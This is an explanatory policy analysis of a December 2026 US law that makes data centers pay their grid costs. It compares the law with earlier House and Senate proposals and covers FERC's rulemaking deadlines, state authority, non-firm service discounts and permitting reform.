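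State commissions also know more about local conditions, such as each utility's spare capacity, and can vary their terms accordingly. FERC could consider these differences too, but under Landsman's proposal it would have to learn the retail costs of private utilities across most of the country. Heinrich's and Schiff's proposals would require less of FERC, because it already regulates the transmission system that their charges would pay for.

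Both sides can cite the risk of litigation. If FERC claimed authority over connections under the existing law, states could sue, and utilities might wait years to learn which rules applied. A new law would settle that question but could raise others. For example, Heinrich's proposal does not explicitly protect state retail rates, so a data center company might argue that a state could not charge it for an upgrade already covered by the federal rule. Schiff's proposal would make that argument harder to win.

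A binding federal rule would not necessarily have taken longer than the voluntary one in the House bill. If Congress had passed Heinrich's proposal in September 2026, FERC would have had to finish its rule by September 2027. Schiff's would have given grid operators another 180 days, until spring 2028, to submit the necessary changes. The House bill would have given states until autumn 2028 just to decide whether they wanted a rule.

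## The December 2026 law

On 30 September, the day the bill failed in the Senate for the second time, four senators released an energy permitting deal that would make data centers pay for the grid whether or not their states agreed. They were Mike Lee and Martin Heinrich, who lead their parties on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, and Shelley Moore Capito and Sheldon Whitehouse, who lead them on the Environment and Public Works Committee. Heinrich said data centers would pay all their associated transmission costs, "rather than relying on a voluntary structure" (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*). Congress passed an amended version after the midterm elections.

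### How a binding rule passed

In June, neither Republican sponsor had seemed likely to deliver such a rule. Lee had said data center legislation was not a priority, and Capito had said data centers were not part of her permitting talks. The deal covered more than data centers, which probably helps explain the change. Republicans could accept a federal rule on data centers in exchange for shorter environmental reviews and limits on lawsuits. Heinrich could present those changes to Democrats alongside more power lines and a mandatory charge. The House bill had offered Senate Democrats nothing in exchange for their support.

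The deal also weakens the argument Jon Husted made to the Senate that day, that "no other options remain" besides the House bill. Heinrich must have known of another option when he voted, since four committee leaders could not have negotiated a text of that length in an afternoon. He still took a risk, because neither chamber had passed the permitting deal.

The senators introduced their deal as S. 5653, which was still in Lee's committee in late November, according to LegiScan's *US Congress SB5653* (2026). They moved it forward by putting the text into an unrelated House bill, H.R. 2347, which Lloyd Smucker, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced in March 2025. That bill exempted damages for sexual abuse, other than punitive damages, from income tax. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) replaced the bill's text with the permitting deal, followed by the tax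 exemption. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *What's in the Senate permitting bill* (2026) dates the amendment to 7 November, four days after the election. The amendment had more than 80 sections, including one called "Ratepayer protection".

The Senate passed the package 62–33 on 19 November, and the House accepted the Senate's version 249–176 on 1 December. Members elected in November do not take office until January, so the outgoing House cast the final vote. Republicans had too few seats to reach either total alone, so both depended on Democratic votes. The package drew much more opposition than the House bill, which only three representatives had opposed. The totals do not show how members felt about the data center rule, because they voted on it together with changes to four major environmental and preservation laws.

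### Which data centers the law covers

The law applies to the owners and operators of "computational load" connected to the bulk-power system, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned* (2026). Computational load includes training and running AI models, providing software services, mining Bitcoin and other computing work at data centers. The bulk-power system is the high-voltage network and the power plants that keep it running. It does not include local distribution lines, so the law probably doesn't apply to a small data center connected to one.

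EconoTimes gives no minimum size for a covered site. The Associated Press described the provision as a requirement on new AI data centers, which suggests that existing ones keep their current terms. A data center under construction may or may not be covered, depending on whether "new" refers to the date it applied for power, signed its contract or started operating. The House bill had used the date of the request or the contract.

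The new law does not cover steel mills or other factories, an exclusion manufacturers had requested from the House committee in July. The Data Center Coalition's complaint that Congress was singling out its industry applies at least as strongly here, because states cannot reject the law.

The law covers both owners and operators, which may also help when a developer builds a data center and rents it out. Otherwise, a utility might have a claim only against a developer with few assets, while the technology company using the building owed nothing. It is less clear how the developer and the technology company would divide the cost, and leases will probably have to address this.

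### What they have to pay

Covered companies must pay the full cost of their electric service and of the infrastructure built to serve them. Utilities may not recover a data center's incremental retail costs from any other customer. EconoTimes lists generation, storage, transmission and distribution among those costs. That makes the rule as broad as the House bill's and broader than Heinrich's earlier proposal, the GRID Savings Act, which covered only connections and transmission.

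For the 300 MW campus in the earlier examples, Heinrich's proposal would have made the company permanently bear only the $50 million cost of its connection. Under the December law, the company appears to owe the entire $600 million, including the network improvements and power plants, if regulators agree that the campus made all of the equipment necessary.

That condition will be difficult to apply, as energy economist Severin Borenstein explains in the Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026), published three days before the signing. The simple case is a data center in an isolated part of the grid, where nobody else will ever use the equipment. In practice, an upgraded substation may also serve later customers. Using a line's spare capacity also has a cost, because others will soon need that capacity. Grid operators face the same problem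 when power plants connect, and generally spread the expense across all users.

The bill's charge for upgrades could fall entirely on whichever customer came second, and the line with spare capacity raises the same problem. If the second customer is a factory or a housing development, the December law may not protect it, because the new equipment was not built for the data center.

### Leaving early

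Before building or upgrading equipment for a covered data center, a utility must obtain financial guarantees or other funding from the operator, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). A company that ends its contract or stops buying power might still have to pay the costs assigned to it.

If the campus closed after six years, the company could still owe the unpaid $420 million. As with the bill, how well other customers were protected would depend on the security the utility held. Regulators will need rules as detailed as AEP Ohio's to decide which guarantees are good enough.

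State tariffs may still be useful because a utility can enforce their minimum monthly payments through ordinary billing while the data center is open. The federal rule would matter most after the minimum contract ends, when AEP Ohio's customers would otherwise pay the rest of the cost.

### Cheaper service for data centers that accept interruptions

Eligible data centers can lower their transmission costs by choosing non-firm service, which the grid operator may cut off when lines are full. If the $200 million of network improvements were needed for only a few dozen hours a year, the campus could avoid the whole expense by agreeing to shut down or use its own generators in those hours.

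A discount on charges for the existing grid is harder to justify, because the grid's costs do not fall when a customer accepts interruptions. But other customers can still benefit. Suppose a transmission system costs $500 million a year and serves 5,000 MW of demand. The table shows what happens when the campus joins without requiring upgrades.

| | Campus pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
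| Campus does not connect | – | $500 million |
| Firm service at the full rate | $28 million | $472 million |
| Non-firm service at half the rate | $15 million | $485 million |

The discount reduces the other customers' savings by about $13 million, but they still pay less than they did before the campus arrived. It would shift costs to them only if the campus paid less than it costs to serve, for example because the operator never interrupted the campus's supply and had to build new lines after all.

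The law separately covers cutting off data centers during emergencies and shortages that grid operators can foresee, EconoTimes reports. The lower rate is therefore not limited to customers that shut down at peak times. Clear authority for such cuts could be important in PJM. In October, FERC had rejected PJM's own plan to interrupt large customers without matching generation, partly because it intruded on state authority.

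### What FERC must do by March 2027

FERC has 90 days from the signing, or until 3 March 2027, to propose a rule and revise its 1994 policy statement on transmission prices. It must issue the final rule within a year of the proposal, so by early March 2028 at the latest. The rule will require utilities to set or change their transmission rates and to analyze incremental transmission costs by a standard method.

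The 1994 statement generally allows a utility to charge a customer the higher of the average cost of the existing grid and the incremental cost of expanding it, but not both. Suppose the campus's charge based on average cost would be $20 million a year, and its $200 million of network improvements cost $10 million a year over 20 years, ignoring interest. It would pay $20 million a year, which covers the improvements and leaves $10 million toward the existing grid. If the improvements cost $500 million, or $25 million a year, it would pay $25 million a year.

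On paper, the existing policy already keeps other customers from losing money, but it fails when the utility classifies the new equipment as a general reliability project. In the $500 million case, the campus would then pay only the average charge of about $20 million, and other customers would make up roughly $5 million a year. A standard analysis could expose this if it applies a strict test of what a utility would have built without the data center. It could also help state regulators trace transmission charges to the customers that caused them.

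FERC may also have to decide whether data centers should pay both charges. The requirement that they bear the full cost of their service and infrastructure could support charging them both. The campus would then owe $30 million a year in the cheaper case. Adam Schiff's proposal would have had a similar result by forbidding refunds. Data center companies are likely to argue that paying twice is unfair when the new equipment also improves the grid for their neighbors.

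The new rule will overlap with work FERC has already begun. Tamborrino and Kirkland (2026) reported in *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers* that FERC ordered regional grid operators in June to show that they could keep infrastructure costs from shifting to ordinary customers. FERC could approve some of the operators' November plans in early 2027 and then require changes to them a year later. It could instead use the best plans as models for the national rule, so that operators would not have to redesign their terms twice.

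### What remains with the states

The law preserves state authority over retail electric service, so state commissions will presumably continue to approve the rates that data centers pay. But it bars utilities from recovering a data center's retail costs from anyone else, so a commission could no longer offer a discount that households pay for. Commissions could still choose between a separate rate class and an individual contract, or set a longer minimum term.

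The harder cases concern what counts as a data center's cost. A state that wants to attract a project could find that a new power plant serves general growth in demand, and then spread the plant's cost across all customers. If the states' authority is read broadly, that decision would be up to the state's utility commission. A narrow reading would let a consumer advocate challenge it as a violation of federal law. The narrow reading would protect customers better, but it would involve federal regulators or courts in the details of state rate cases.

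The constitutional risk seems modest under *FERC v. Mississippi*, because the law directly limits what utilities may charge instead of ordering state commissions to write regulations.

FERC does not set transmission rates in most of Texas, so its new rule will probably have little effect on the many data centers planned there. Texas customers would have to rely on the state's own rules and on the ban on shifting retail costs, if that ban applies to them.

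### How the law compares with the bill

| | The bill (H.R. 9340) | The December law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | States consider a standard and may reject it | Binding |
| Customers covered | Data centers of at least 100 MW, in the version the House passed | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines on the bulk-power system |
| Costs covered | Generation, transmission and distribution upgrades | The same, plus storage and the cost of service |
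| Security before construction | Required in states that adopt the standard | Required |
| Customer leaves early | Still owes the cost of upgrades | May still owe the costs assigned to it |
| Non-firm service | No specific discount | Lower transmission costs |
| Role of FERC | None | Writes a national rule on transmission costs |
| Main deadline | States decide within two years | Final FERC rule by about March 2028 |

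Much of the law's retail provision closely matches the bill. Both charge data centers for incremental costs, require security before construction and address customers that leave. The law's focus on computing also matches the House committee's July change. The law removes the opt-out, which was the bill's central weakness.

The transmission provision is closer to Heinrich's earlier proposal, which would also have had FERC write a national rule. A national rule could address costs that cross state borders, such as those in Maryland's dispute over regional lines. No state could have addressed those costs by adopting the bill's standard.

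The law is also a little faster than the bill would have been. FERC's final rule is due about six months before the states' deadline would have been had the bill passed in September, although utilities will then need time to change their rates. Data centers that sign contracts in the meantime could be the hardest to deal with, especially if companies rush to finish negotiations before the details are settled.

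The law's cost requirement is stronger than the companies' pledge because it is legally binding, but the pledge goes further on new supply. According to EconoTimes, the law determines who pays for a power plant but does not require a data center to provide one.

### Wholesale prices

The difference between paying for power and supplying it matters where power is scarce. Borenstein points out that when a data center pays for its own electricity, it doesn't change the balance of supply and demand that sets the price for everyone else. Charging it for new lines and substations would therefore do little to reduce PJM's extra capacity charges or prevent the rise in wholesale prices forecast for Texas.

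Borenstein doubts that policy should usually correct such effects. He notes that nobody expects natural gas exporters to compensate Americans for higher gas prices, or electric car owners to compensate other electricity customers. Higher prices move money from buyers to sellers and encourage sellers to produce more. He acknowledges that data centers might be different because their demand is growing so quickly. The case for treating them differently is strongest in PJM, where high capacity prices have attracted little new supply.

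One remedy is to require data centers to bring new capacity with them. This is also complicated, according to the Energy Institute Blog, because the extra demand will have only a small effect on prices in most hours. A new plant would therefore help other customers most if it were available in the few hours when the grid is short of power. A data center that reliably stopped using the grid in those hours could have much the same effect as a new plant. The law's provisions on interruptions could therefore do more to limit wholesale prices than its rules on who pays, but only if the provisions apply when generation is scarce as well as when lines are full.

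### The case for faster permitting

The sponsors expect the rest of the law to lower prices by increasing supply. Heinrich's fact sheet emphasizes FERC's stronger power to approve major interstate transmission lines, which the agency can consider at the same time as state regulators. Regions would have to plan transmission for future demand, and grid operators would have to use automated systems to connect new power plants sooner. Small generators and groups of home batteries would gain access to wholesale markets. Federal land managers would have 60 days to process geothermal drilling permits.

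The 7 November amendment also included several sections relevant to problems identified in the evidence about household bills. One concerned local transmission planning, which the Union of Concerned Scientists had criticized for weak oversight. Another banned rights of first refusal, which let the existing utility build a new line before competitors can bid for it. More competition could reduce what customers pay for approved lines. A section on collecting data about computational loads could improve demand forecasts.

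ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026) argues for the act from the viewpoint of a conservative clean energy group. It praises the enforceable deadlines for environmental reviews, the limits on lawsuits against approved projects and the assurance that a permit will stay valid once granted. A developer deciding whether to finance a power plant has good reason to value that assurance, since a canceled permit can make years of spending worthless.

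Some Democrats who backed permitting reform worried about how the administration would use it. Josh Harder of California warned that the administration would "pay a very high price" if it continued what he called a political vendetta against solar and wind projects, according to *Permitting bill heads to Trump's desk as Democrats eye additional reforms* (DiGangi, 2026). Delays to these projects would also affect electricity bills, by reducing the new supply that is supposed to bring prices down.

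The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) promises faster permits, lower costs and more jobs. Whether costs fall depends on how much new supply companies build and how quickly demand grows. Permits are only one obstacle to building that supply, and faster reviews would not shorten the waiting list for gas turbines or produce more transformers.

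Environmental groups objected that faster permitting would also speed up data center construction. That could affect household bills as well as pollution, because developers can usually finish a data center sooner than a utility can finish a long transmission line. The law could therefore increase demand before it adds much supply. In regions with spare capacity, that might do little harm and could even lower rates. In PJM, it could raise wholesale prices in the years before the new plants and lines open, and the law's cost rules would give households little protection from that increase.
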